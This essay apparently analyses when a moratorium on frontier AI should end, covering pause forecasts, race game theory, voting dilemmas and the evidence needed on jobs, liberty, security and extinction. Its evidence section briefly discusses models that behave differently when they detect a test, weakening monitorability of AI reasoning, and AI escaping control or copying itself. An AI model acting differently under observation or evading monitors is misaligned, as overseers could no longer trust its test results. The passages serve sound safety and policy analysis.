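The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, welcomed the essay but thinks the measures are far too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates of how much time the measures would gain. A 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue.

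These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. Still, they show that the length of a pause is a poor guide to its effect. By these estimates, office workers would gain a few months, but no condition specifies what governments should do for them in that time.

Lifland's group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China, to prevent dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. The group expects this to take many years. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree largely about how long the safety work will take. The American lead over China might be long enough for a year of safety work, but if the work took ten years, no lead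 would be long enough and only an agreement with China would help.

In July 2026, AI company employees made a more modest request. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and has since reached 1,171, according to its own site, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asks for the means to carry out a halt if people later decide they need one, but it doesn't ask for a halt itself, so it needs no exit condition.

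Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, signed the letter. In February Kaplan had defended the end of the company's pause pledge by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The two positions are compatible, because someone who thinks it makes little sense for one company to stop alone has good reason to want tools that would let all of them stop together. Those tools would also make it easier to end a halt in steps, because governments could raise a limit slightly and check that nobody had exceeded it.

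### When a rival keeps going

Many people think a rival's progress should end a halt, whether or not the original harms have been addressed. Finke's withdrawal clause exists mainly for this case. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland's group would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. Scher and colleagues' draft would instead keep the halt in place and stop the rival, first with sanctions and then with force if necessary.

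Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to study when a country gains by pausing. One co-author is Anthony Aguirre, whose institute published the superintelligence statement. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both. Whether a state gains by pausing depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, how far apart they are in the race, and how much more the winner gains than the loser.

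A simplified version with two equal states shows the reasoning. Let a safe win be worth 1, second place 0, and a catastrophe −2.5, and suppose that each state that races adds its own 15% risk of catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of an eventual safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses can expect 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2.5, or 0.475, so it would do slightly better to pause too.

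Now suppose the other state is already racing. If the first state joins in, the chance that both keep control is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and the first state can expect about −0.33. If it pauses, it can expect −0.15 × 2.5, or about −0.38, so it should race. With these numbers, both states prefer a joint halt, but each has reason to leave as soon as the other does. If a catastrophe were worth −3, however, a state would do better to pause even while its rival raced, because the added danger from joining the race would outweigh the chance of winning.

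A rival's progress is therefore a good reason to end a halt only if a government fears coming second more than it fears catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a stable moratorium look limited now, particularly between states that are close together. They argue that governments and the public are coming to see loss of control as worse than they once did, which would make a halt easier to sustain. Most of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, and it is unclear how much these influence the officials who would decide.

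A halt tied to a rival's progress also gives other people some influence over how long it lasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Stricter chip export controls, for example, could lengthen the time Americans felt able to wait. But they could also convince China that the halt was a trick to keep it behind, which would make a joint agreement harder to reach.

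Progress on safety could make a halt less stable. Suppose researchers cut the risk that racing causes a catastrophe from 15% to 5%, and a catastrophe is still worth −2.5. A state that raced while the other paused could then expect a payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2.5, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for keeping the halt. Each state would want to break the agreement, although a 5% risk of catastrophe is still far above what most people would call safe. Governments would be most tempted to leave when the research was going well but wasn't finished. By then, those that had joined because of jobs or liberty might have received nothing.

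## Which harms must be dealt with before a restriction is lifted

When officials lifted the halts on modified crops and police facial recognition, some of the harms remained. Food labels didn't keep pollen out of neighboring fields, and an accuracy score couldn't determine how much surveillance to allow. Whether lifting a halt after solving only one harm is a mistake depends on whether the reasons for it are separately sufficient, meaning each would justify the halt alone, or jointly sufficient, meaning they justify it only together. The texts behind moratoria seldom specify which kind of reasons they rest on.

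### What one remaining harm can justify

If each reason is sufficient on its own, officials must deal with every harm before lifting the moratorium, because any harm that remains still justifies it. The parents at the closed bridge thought the crashes alone were reason to close it, so they want it kept closed even though the steel has been repaired. The organizers of the 2015 gene editing summit likewise held that a lack of either safety or societal consensus was enough to rule out edited babies.

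If the reasons justified the moratorium only in combination, it can be right to lift it while some harm remains. Suppose the council would not have closed the bridge because of noise alone, but thought that the noise and the crashes together justified the detour. Once the approach road is safe, the bridge should reopen, even though it is as loud as before. The neighbors may still deserve quieter asphalt or a limit on trucks at night.

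Some of the reasons people give for a halt never helped justify it. A halt on data center construction, for instance, does little about deepfakes. Other harms would shrink during a halt, but a less drastic measure would reduce them just as well. If a fair electricity tariff would protect households, their bills are mainly a reason to adopt the tariff. Both kinds of harm need their own remedies and shouldn't be conditions for lifting the halt. Otherwise, the people harmed may have to wait until everything else is settled, and developers have to wait for a law that has little to do with the halt.

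The all-conditions rule in Sanders's data center bill ignores these differences. It would be the right rule if each unmet condition justified a national halt by itself. That is plausible for AI products that threaten the future of humanity, but hardly anyone would stop every data center in the country because the builders had no registered apprenticeships. Under the bill, either problem would be enough to prolong the moratorium.

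Supporters can test whether a reason is sufficient by asking whether they would still impose the halt if every other harm were solved. They will often disagree. If fin whale numbers had recovered, a government that objected to killing whales at all would still have kept the whaling moratorium, while one that worried only about those numbers would not. Whether a reason is sufficient therefore depends on a person's values as well as the facts, and members of a coalition can list the same four reasons while disagreeing about which would justify the halt alone.

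### Adding up four harms

An example with invented numbers shows how jointly sufficient reasons work. A country has halted the development of a kind of AI, and its officials score the harms the halt prevents: 3 for jobs, 3 for liberty, 4 for security and 9 for extinction. The halt's drawbacks, lost growth and delayed medicines, score 8, so it is worth keeping as long as the harms not yet dealt with add up to more than 8. At first they add up to 19. Extinction alone would justify the halt, and so would the other three harms together, but none of those three would be enough alone.

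Researchers then make the technology much safer and cut the extinction score to 1. The total is now 11 (3 for jobs, 3 for liberty, 4 for security and 1 for extinction), so the halt stays even though the main reason for it has almost gone. Next, a treaty removes the security harm. The total falls to 7, which is less than the harm the halt itself causes, so the halt can end even though the harms to jobs and liberty are unchanged. Workers and civil libertarians would be disappointed, but on these numbers a longer halt would do more harm than it prevented, so they would do better to press for employment and privacy laws.

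Officials could also have ended the halt without the treaty. They could have left security at 4 and removed the harms to jobs and liberty, bringing the total harm to 5. Or they could have cut each of the three harms by 1.5, bringing the total to 6.5 without fully solving any of them. When several reasons are jointly sufficient for a halt, many combinations of changes would justify lifting it, so a fixed list of conditions is a poor fit.

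A halt should also end if its burden grows to outweigh the harms it prevents. If the burden had risen from 8 to 12, the halt should have ended when the harms were at 11, before anybody signed the treaty. Wisconsin and West Virginia made a similar judgment when they repealed their limits on new reactors because they needed electricity. Lifting part of a halt reduces its burden and can make the rest easier to justify. If officials exempted medical research and the burden fell to 4, remaining harms of 7 would be reason enough to keep the other restrictions.

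People would dispute every number in this example. A government that scored jobs at 6 instead of 3 would get a total of 10 after the treaty and would vote to continue. Finke suggests asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they see and how best to address each one, and expects many contradictory answers but thinks the survey could also reveal unexpected agreement. Even if it didn't, negotiators would learn which scores they disagree on.

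### A separate limit for extinction

Simple addition can give a bad answer when one of the harms is extinction. If the original total were 19, and governments completely solved the problems of jobs, liberty and security but reduced the extinction score only from 9 to 7, the new total would be 7. By this method the halt should end, although most of the danger to everyone's life would remain, because better employment and privacy laws had lowered the total.

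One objection to this result is that extinction makes the other improvements worthless, since a retraining program can't help people who have died. Another is that nobody could correct the mistake, whereas a government could compensate people who lost their jobs. The extinction score is also the least reliable of the four, so a harm that officials score at 7 might deserve a 14.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) makes a more general argument against adding different kinds of harm together. He argues that human goods are "plural and diverse" and that ranking them on a single scale distorts them, because people value things in different ways as well as by different amounts. Sunstein was writing about areas of law such as free speech and property, but the argument also applies to a halt on AI. Taken strictly, it counts against adding lost liberty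 to lost jobs as much as against adding extinction to either. Officials still have to decide when to lift the halt, so a reasonable compromise is to add up the harms that people do trade against one another in practice and set a separate limit for the risk of extinction.

Under such a rule, officials would add up the scores only after the extinction score had fallen to 1 or below. The halt would stay in place in the case where only extinction remained, at 7. It would still end in the earlier case, where extinction had fallen to 1, the treaty had removed the security harm, and jobs and liberty scored 3 each.

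Deciding how low the limit should be is much harder. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate the world to enforce a halt. That is a reason to start a halt, but it doesn't follow that governments should lift one when the chance falls to 9%. Scher and colleagues also want world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, which governments could do after the risk of extinction had fallen below the limit.

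Delay also harms people. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the interests of people who are already alive. Most of them will die of disease or old age unless medicine improves enormously, so they might rationally accept a high risk of extinction for a chance at much longer and better lives. The old and the sick would have more reason to hurry than the young. Bostrom does not claim that this is "the correct stance", and it leaves out everyone who might be born later. But it does show the harm in requiring zero risk before lifting a moratorium. Nobody is likely to prove that the risk is zero, and people would keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured.

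### Three members with three worries

Suppose a council of three people must decide whether to lift a halt imposed over concerns about jobs, liberty and extinction. All three accept the all-conditions rule, so each will vote to lift the halt only if they think every harm has been dealt with. But each thinks a different harm remains.

| | Jobs dealt with? | Liberty dealt with? | Extinction dealt with? | Lift the halt? |
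|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

If the council votes on each harm separately, it will find that all three have been dealt with and will have to lift the halt, even though every member wants to keep it. If it votes only on whether to lift the halt, it will unanimously keep it. A developer who then asked which harm still needed work would get no answer that a majority supported.

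List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the discursive dilemma. In their example, three workers must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so each claim has a two-to-one majority, yet all three workers reject the purchase. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts. On a three-judge court, two judges can find that a contract existed and two can find that the defendant's conduct would have broken it, while only one believes both and would hold the defendant liable. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, argue that the problem causes much the same "mischief" in political decisions.

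A better voting system can't remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit prove that no method can meet all of the following conditions. The method must accept any rational combination of the members' views, give each member equal weight and treat every question alike. The group's resulting views must cover every question, be consistent and include whatever follows from them. People who design a council therefore have to relax at least one of these conditions.

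The dilemma disappears if the members can be placed in a line so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side and those who answer no are all on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. Suppose Member A thought that all three harms remained, Member B thought that only extinction remained, and Member C thought that none did. The council would decide by two to one that extinction remained, and by the same margin to keep the halt. These members differ in how cautious they are, whereas the members in the table worry about different harms, as supporters of a moratorium with several reasons usually do.

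A council could instead require a larger majority. According to a result List and Pettit cite, a group's decisions are guaranteed to be consistent if each needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, where k is the number of questions. The table has four questions, counting the final one, so each decision would need more than three quarters of the votes, and all three members would have to agree. The council would then agree to keep the halt but take no position on any of the harms. List and Pettit warn that a group that could act only with such broad agreement might end up in "suspended animation". If the council couldn't agree on the final question, the default rule would decide the outcome.

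Voting on each condition separately makes members say which harm they think remains. They then can't easily raise a new objection each time someone meets an old one, as the whaling countries accused their opponents of doing. Voting only on whether to lift the restriction prevents a result that nobody wants. This matters most when the members represent people with a direct stake, such as workers and citizens under surveillance. Following the majority on each condition seems more acceptable when the members are officials who answer factual questions on behalf of others.

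But a majority could also outvote the one member who was right about extinction. The council could therefore decide about jobs and liberty by simple majority, but require unanimity that the extinction risk has been dealt with. In the table, Member C's objection would keep the halt in place, and the council could tell developers what remained to be done. This rule drops the assumption in List and Pettit's proof that all questions are treated equally. It also lets one stubborn or badly informed member prolong the halt, so it is suitable only for irreversible harms.

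### The price of requiring everything

The all-conditions rule makes a halt much harder to end than any one condition would on its own. Suppose there are four independent conditions, each with a 70% chance of being met within ten years. The chance that all four are met in that time is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. For the halt to have a 70% chance of ending, each condition would need about a 91% chance of being met. The table compares this rule with three looser ones, using the same invented 70%.

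| Conditions required | Chance that the halt can end | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 24% | None of the four harms |
| Any three | 65% | Any one harm, including extinction |
| Extinction and at least two others | 55% | Jobs, liberty or security |
| Extinction alone | 70% | Jobs, liberty and security |

Allowing the moratorium to be lifted while one harm remains unresolved nearly triples the chance that it ends. Requiring that the remaining harm not be extinction lowers that chance by only about ten percentage points, which seems worth accepting to rule out the worst mistake.

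The conditions probably wouldn't be independent in practice. A single election might bring in a government that passed both an employment law and a privacy law, which would raise the chance of meeting all four conditions, though never above 70%. But meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet, since a more controllable AI could be a greater threat to jobs and liberty. If such conflicts were strong enough, the chance of meeting all four could fall to zero.

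Supporters who add conditions may not notice their combined effect. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of being met, adding a fifth lowers the chance of meeting them all from 24% to 17%, and with ten conditions it is about 3%. Ten groups could each add one reasonable demand and together create something close to a permanent ban, which none of them had proposed. But if each harm would justify the halt alone, the halt should continue for as long as any of them remains, even if it is unlikely to end.

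### The fear that a halt never ends

Opponents of an AI pause often argue that a temporary pause would become permanent. Somebody could always find a reason to wait another year, and people with new objections could take over from those who had started the pause. Computer chips and training methods might also keep improving during the pause, so the first systems built afterward would be a sudden leap in capability. Ending the pause would then look more dangerous the longer it lasted.

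Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that the choice is between rushing ahead and "taking the time to do the job properly", not between having the benefits now and never having them. He and his co-author would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

This is a good answer to anyone who suspects Yudkowsky of wanting a permanent ban. It is less reassuring about a coalition, because some of his allies object even to safe superintelligence. Wanting a halt to end also doesn't provide a way to end it. The governments that voted for the whaling moratorium promised a review by 1990, and the moratorium is still in force.

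The older cases support the fear only in part. California's moratorium has lasted 50 years, but the country still has no approved way to dispose of nuclear waste, so the moratorium's length alone doesn't show that it should have ended. Agreements with no end date sometimes end. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed for an unlimited period to restrict defenses against nuclear missiles. As Finke recounts, the United States withdrew in 2002, when President George W. Bush argued that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed. The United States withdrew because it judged the treaty's drawbacks too great, without any list of conditions having been met.

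An AI halt might end the same way if its conditions looked impossible to meet. A powerful country would have more reason to withdraw if it expected the halt to last forever than if it could see how to meet the conditions. Strict conditions could therefore shorten a halt, and the country that left would be the one most eager to build the technology.

Supporters can also make a long halt easier to bear. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, the United States and China agree to prevent runaway AI improvement and verify each other's compliance. They spend a decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Meanwhile, economic growth still roughly doubles every year. People wouldn't have to give up the benefits of AI while they wait, so they would have less reason to abandon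 the plan early. Such growth would be extraordinary, though, and a scenario isn't evidence that governments would behave this way.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Sunstein explains why supporters of a halt often shouldn't try to settle their reasons before they impose it. People can agree on a result and on a modest explanation for it while disagreeing about fundamental principles, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they believe they have a duty to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because the species might yield new medicines.

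Such agreements let people in a divided society act together without attacking one another's deepest beliefs, and those who lose a decision don't have to accept that their whole outlook is wrong. Sunstein's best example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Its seven members couldn't agree on whether punishment should reflect what criminals deserve or deter future crime, so they based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given before. Sunstein warns that agreement doesn't make a rule good, since those earlier sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice.

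A moratorium can be an agreement of this kind. In 1982, governments that feared for whale stocks and governments that objected to killing whales could both vote for a catch limit of zero. But lifting a moratorium is a new decision, which the original agreement doesn't settle. If chemists learned to make every useful medicine without wild plants or animals, people who had supported the species law for the medicines might accept its repeal, but people who had supported it for other reasons would not.

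Drafters often cover this gap with a vague standard in the exit condition, such as "strong public buy-in" or "broad societal consensus." Sunstein describes a similar habit in American regulation, where legislators agree that a rule must be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave others to decide what that means. Supporters of a moratorium can then agree on a specific halt and a vague condition for ending it, but this only postpones their disagreement until someone asks to proceed.

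Sunstein (1995) notes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people disagree about an abstraction, they can move to something more specific. For a moratorium, that could mean lifting only part of it. A council that can't agree on why it halted AI might still agree to allow a system that reads medical scans and to keep forbidding one that can copy itself onto other computers.

### Remedies that could split the coalition

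Separate laws are the most direct way to deal with separate harms. They can start helping people at once, and nobody has to weigh unemployment against surveillance. Two signers of the 2025 superintelligence statement already address harms separately. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, they explain that they held back from earlier appeals to pause AI but signed this statement because of existential risk. They are also involved in a basic income pilot in New York's Hudson Valley, so they can support people's incomes without making income a condition for ending the prohibition.

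Dealing with each harm separately can break up the coalition that supports a moratorium. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55 of 100 legislators support one: 30 because of the risk of extinction, 15 because of jobs and 10 because of liberty. If the legislature passes an employment law that satisfies the 15, only 40 will vote to renew the moratorium. If renewal requires a majority, the moratorium will end even though nobody has reduced the risk of extinction.

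The 30 who fear extinction would therefore have a motive to obstruct the employment law, to keep their allies dissatisfied. Some opponents of whaling behaved a little like this when they spent years negotiating rules for a hunt they never wanted to allow. Keeping a coalition together by leaving its members' problems unsolved is hard to defend. If 60 legislators no longer want the halt, those who still do should have to persuade them that the risk of extinction is enough reason to keep it.

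A coalition can also stay together by asking for less. Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed the July 2026 letter on tools for pacing AI, even though its tone is milder than Thomas's own view, which puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40%. According to a comment in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Thomas still thinks the text is probably close to the best possible "for this level of consensus". Asking for less worked in this case because the letter didn't need an exit condition.

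Partial lifting is harder for a coalition because someone has to decide which uses to allow, and a choice based on one harm may ignore the rest, as defenders of small farms found with the EU's new rules on gene-edited plants. Limits based on what AI can do might match the harms better. Finke suggests that governments could restrict AI that can copy itself, carry out cyberattacks or do a large share of today's mental work, instead of restricting computing power. Governments could then lift the limit on mental work once they had dealt with the harm to jobs, and keep the limit on cyberattacks. Finke cautions that nobody yet has a reliable way to define these levels of ability.

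Ranking the conditions would prevent a minor one from holding up everything else. But List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which questions should come first, and allies who learn that their concern ranks last may leave. An expiry date avoids that argument, because supporters can renew a halt for whatever reasons they have at the time, as the Swiss parliament has done five times. But if the halt is meant to prevent extinction, a deadlock in the legislature could let it lapse while the risk was as high as ever.

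Drafters could combine the two by giving different harms different defaults. The moratorium would stay in force until the risk of extinction fell below the agreed limit. It would then continue for a fixed period, perhaps two years, while legislators addressed the harms to jobs and liberty, and would end unless they renewed it. Workers would get time and a public vote, but no veto, and by then the people who had supported the moratorium because of extinction risk might have stopped helping them. Labor groups would have to decide whether two guaranteed years were worth more than a place on a list of conditions that might never all be met.

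## What evidence is demanded, and from whom

Every rule for lifting a moratorium assumes that somebody can tell whether governments have dealt with a harm. No single person or group could judge this for all of jobs, liberty, security and extinction. An AI developer can test its own model, but it can't show that employers will share the gains with workers or that the police will respect a limit on surveillance. Labor economists and judges know more about those questions, but few of them could say whether a model is likely to escape human control.

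### What a clean test record is worth

A developer that tests a model and observes no harm has not shown that the model is safe. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. If the model complied with one such request in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate of compliance is below one in 1,000, but a model that received a million dangerous requests a day could still comply with hundreds of them.

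The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model doesn't act differently when it detects a test. To show that a model is safe, a developer would have to explain why it won't fail in untested situations, as an engineer can calculate a bridge's load limit without driving every possible truck over it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended.

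The value of a good record as evidence depends on the harm. If a new system puts more clerks out of work than expected, officials can see it in the statistics and respond, so a good record and continued monitoring may be enough. A good record is much less reassuring about extinction, because the first observed failure could kill everyone.

An absence of incidents is also weaker evidence if nobody could have noticed one. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, so that it can block harmful steps. Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible in leading models before their release, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a moratorium were set to end after two years without a serious incident, worse monitoring would make that condition easier to meet. Drafters could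 guard against this by also requiring that monitors catch failures planted by testers.

### One company's redacted evidence

People could lose control of AI if it sped up its own development faster than they could check the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the fullest outside look at whether this has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic let METR interview its staff and see data on training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

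Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of much of the redacted material, even after seeing it.

The chair of the House of Commons business committee, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company's UK head, Pip White (2026), refused on December 4 because the missing information could help other developers go faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and argued that the committee needs evidence to judge the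 risks to the country. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should subpoena the company.

Byrne's request is reasonable, since a committee can read a document without publishing it. Anthropic's reason for secrecy would also weaken during a moratorium that applied to every developer, because rivals couldn't immediately use what they learned. A law imposing a moratorium could therefore require companies to show their evidence to whoever decides when to lift it. But companies would still worry about giving rivals an advantage after it ended.

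A company's published conclusions can also differ from what its evidence supports. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the same report Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public sentence sounded more certain than the private report, though it wasn't false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

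An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that a survey on the use of its model had a small sample and coarse questions. Outside reviewers can evidently find weaknesses that the public would miss, at least when a company gives them access. But METR's estimate concerns the speed of progress, which affects how long people have to prepare. Slower progress wouldn't show that a model was safe, so even the unredacted report would be more useful for deciding when to start a halt than when to end one.

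### Government testers and hired auditors

Evidence about security is harder to share, because part of it is other countries' secrets. Testers can find out whether a model helps people break into computers and whether a thief could steal its weights, but testing a model can't reveal what a rival government is building. Intelligence agencies may know, but they can seldom publish it, so most people would have to trust their judgment.

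An MP asked the British government about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt advanced AI on safety grounds. In its written answer of December 3, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the government said that its AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before deployment, and promised details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. It didn't mention the proposals. Britain therefore has a capable tester, but the institute's findings have no stated role in starting or ending a halt. Testing before deployment also comes too late for models that a company is already using in its own research.

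The United States relies on promises by AI companies. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the September 2026 accord as a self-regulatory plan based on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that the six companies that signed it have since set dates. By December 31, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

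The accord improves on letting companies grade themselves in private, but it would make a poor exit condition as it stands. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The companies will hire the auditors a month before the standards are due, and will set those standards themselves. None of the dated commitments concerns jobs or surveillance, so even a perfect audit would not address those harms. Abbott's audit in Texas also had no standard for what counted as a good answer.

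### Four measurements of jobs

Public data are better for jobs than for the other three harms, but economists still disagree about how AI has affected employment. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations weren't losing their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones.

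*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Employers mostly adjusted by employing fewer people rather than cutting pay.

Edlich and Slok (2026) found nearly the opposite in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They measured exposure by how people used Anthropic's Claude, and compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the most exposed occupations after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. The fall was larger among low earners, and top earners saw no significant change.

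Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, though many people had expected AI to hurt this group first. The result held when they compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

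These results are less contradictory than they look, because the researchers studied different groups, measures and years. Still, a company that wanted to end a moratorium could cite the findings on graduates, and a union that wanted to keep it could cite the findings on young workers in the payroll data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* was also revised in August 2026, as working papers often are. A condition about jobs would therefore have to specify the measure, the comparison group and the agency that does the calculation before the results are known.

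Even a good measure would cover only the AI that employers already use. Nobody can observe what a superintelligence would do to employment while a moratorium prevents anyone from building one. Developers can help by publishing data on how people use their models, such as the Anthropic data that Edlich and Slok used. But whether workers receive a share of the gains depends on employers, unions and tax law.

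### Checking that the police obey

As of late 2026, legal limits on surveillance are uneven. The EU restricts live facial recognition by police, while American rules vary by state and city. Police in New Orleans got around the rules that applied to them, so although a statute is good evidence of what police are allowed to do, it is weak evidence of their actual practice.

Checking a condition about liberty would require records of use and inspectors with access to them. Even then, a clean inspection might be weak evidence of compliance. If police ran 10,000 searches in a year and 50 were improper, inspectors who checked a random 2% of all searches would have about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of finding none of the 50. Checking 10% would cut that chance to about 0.5%. The calculation also assumes complete records, but Virginia's official count missed three departments.

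AI developers can refuse to sell to the police, design a system that logs every search, or forbid some uses in their contracts. But neither they nor the government can promise that its surveillance laws will remain in place after the next election. The most anyone could show is that limits exist, that an independent body enforces them, and that inspectors have found few violations over some period.

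| Harm | Evidence that bears on it | Who can produce it | Who could judge it | The most it can show | Available in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Employment, wages, time taken to find work, laws that share the gains | Statistics agencies, payroll firms, economists, legislatures | Legislatures, after hearing from workers | The harm from AI already in use | Good data, but conflicting studies |
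| Liberty | Surveillance laws, search records, inspections | Police, inspectors, courts, journalists | Courts and legislatures | Limits exist and inspectors have found few violations | European limits, uneven American ones, little inspection |
| Security | Tests of misuse and theft, intelligence about rivals | Developers, government testers, intelligence agencies | Governments and their allies | Resistance to known attacks and known rivals | British tests before deployment, American auditors not yet at work |
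| Extinction | Tests of dangerous abilities, monitoring, an explanation of why control would last | Developers, outside evaluators, independent scientists | Scientists on the size of the risk, the public or its representatives on how much to accept | No disaster so far, unless somebody finds a sound explanation | A redacted review of one company, and monitoring that is getting harder |

Extinction is the only harm for which evidence could in principle show safety in advance, because researchers might one day understand why a system stays under control. It is also the harm for which they are furthest from having such evidence. For the other harms, people would be judging how employers, police and foreign governments are likely to behave, which no test of a model can settle.

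### How mixed reasons affect the evidence

Nobody seems to have compared the evidence produced under moratoria that rest on one reason with the evidence produced under moratoria that rest on several. A few older cases offer hints, but they differ in many other ways, and some suggest opposite conclusions.

Officials may accept easily obtained evidence in place of evidence that is harder to get. Virginia's accuracy rule is the clearest case, because legislators had a score for errors but nothing comparable for surveillance. Similarly, labeling rules in Europe ended a halt that seven governments had tied to proof of no adverse effect. The whaling commission, by contrast, had a cautious, thoroughly tested way to set catch limits, but its members refused to let that stand in for inspection or for the moral question. Swiss legislators likewise extended their moratorium after a national research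 program found that modified crops did no harm.

The difference probably lies in who wanted the halt to end. Virginia's police and a software company wanted access, and a simple majority could grant it, so the accuracy score gave legislators a justification for doing so. Opponents of whaling had enough votes to ignore the catch formula. An experimenter could test this by showing legislators the same surveillance proposal with and without an accuracy score, then asking how well the proposal protected privacy. With an AI moratorium, the tempting substitute would be model tests, because companies already have them and can improve their results on them.

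Adding conditions can also add judges, each of whom may refuse. Sanders's data center bill would involve Congress, federal reviewers of AI products and local communities, though the communities would decide only about their own sites. For genome editing, the 2015 summit added a second judge by calling for society's consent as well as scientists' verdict on safety. But New York's order concerns several harms, and a single department's study ends the pause. California's moratorium officially concerns only nuclear waste, yet it involves a federal agency, the state's energy commission and the legislature. The number of judges seems to depend more on how drafters write the exit conditions than on how many harms they list. List and Pettit proved that a council voting on several questions can contradict itself, but their proof doesn't establish how often this happens in real councils.

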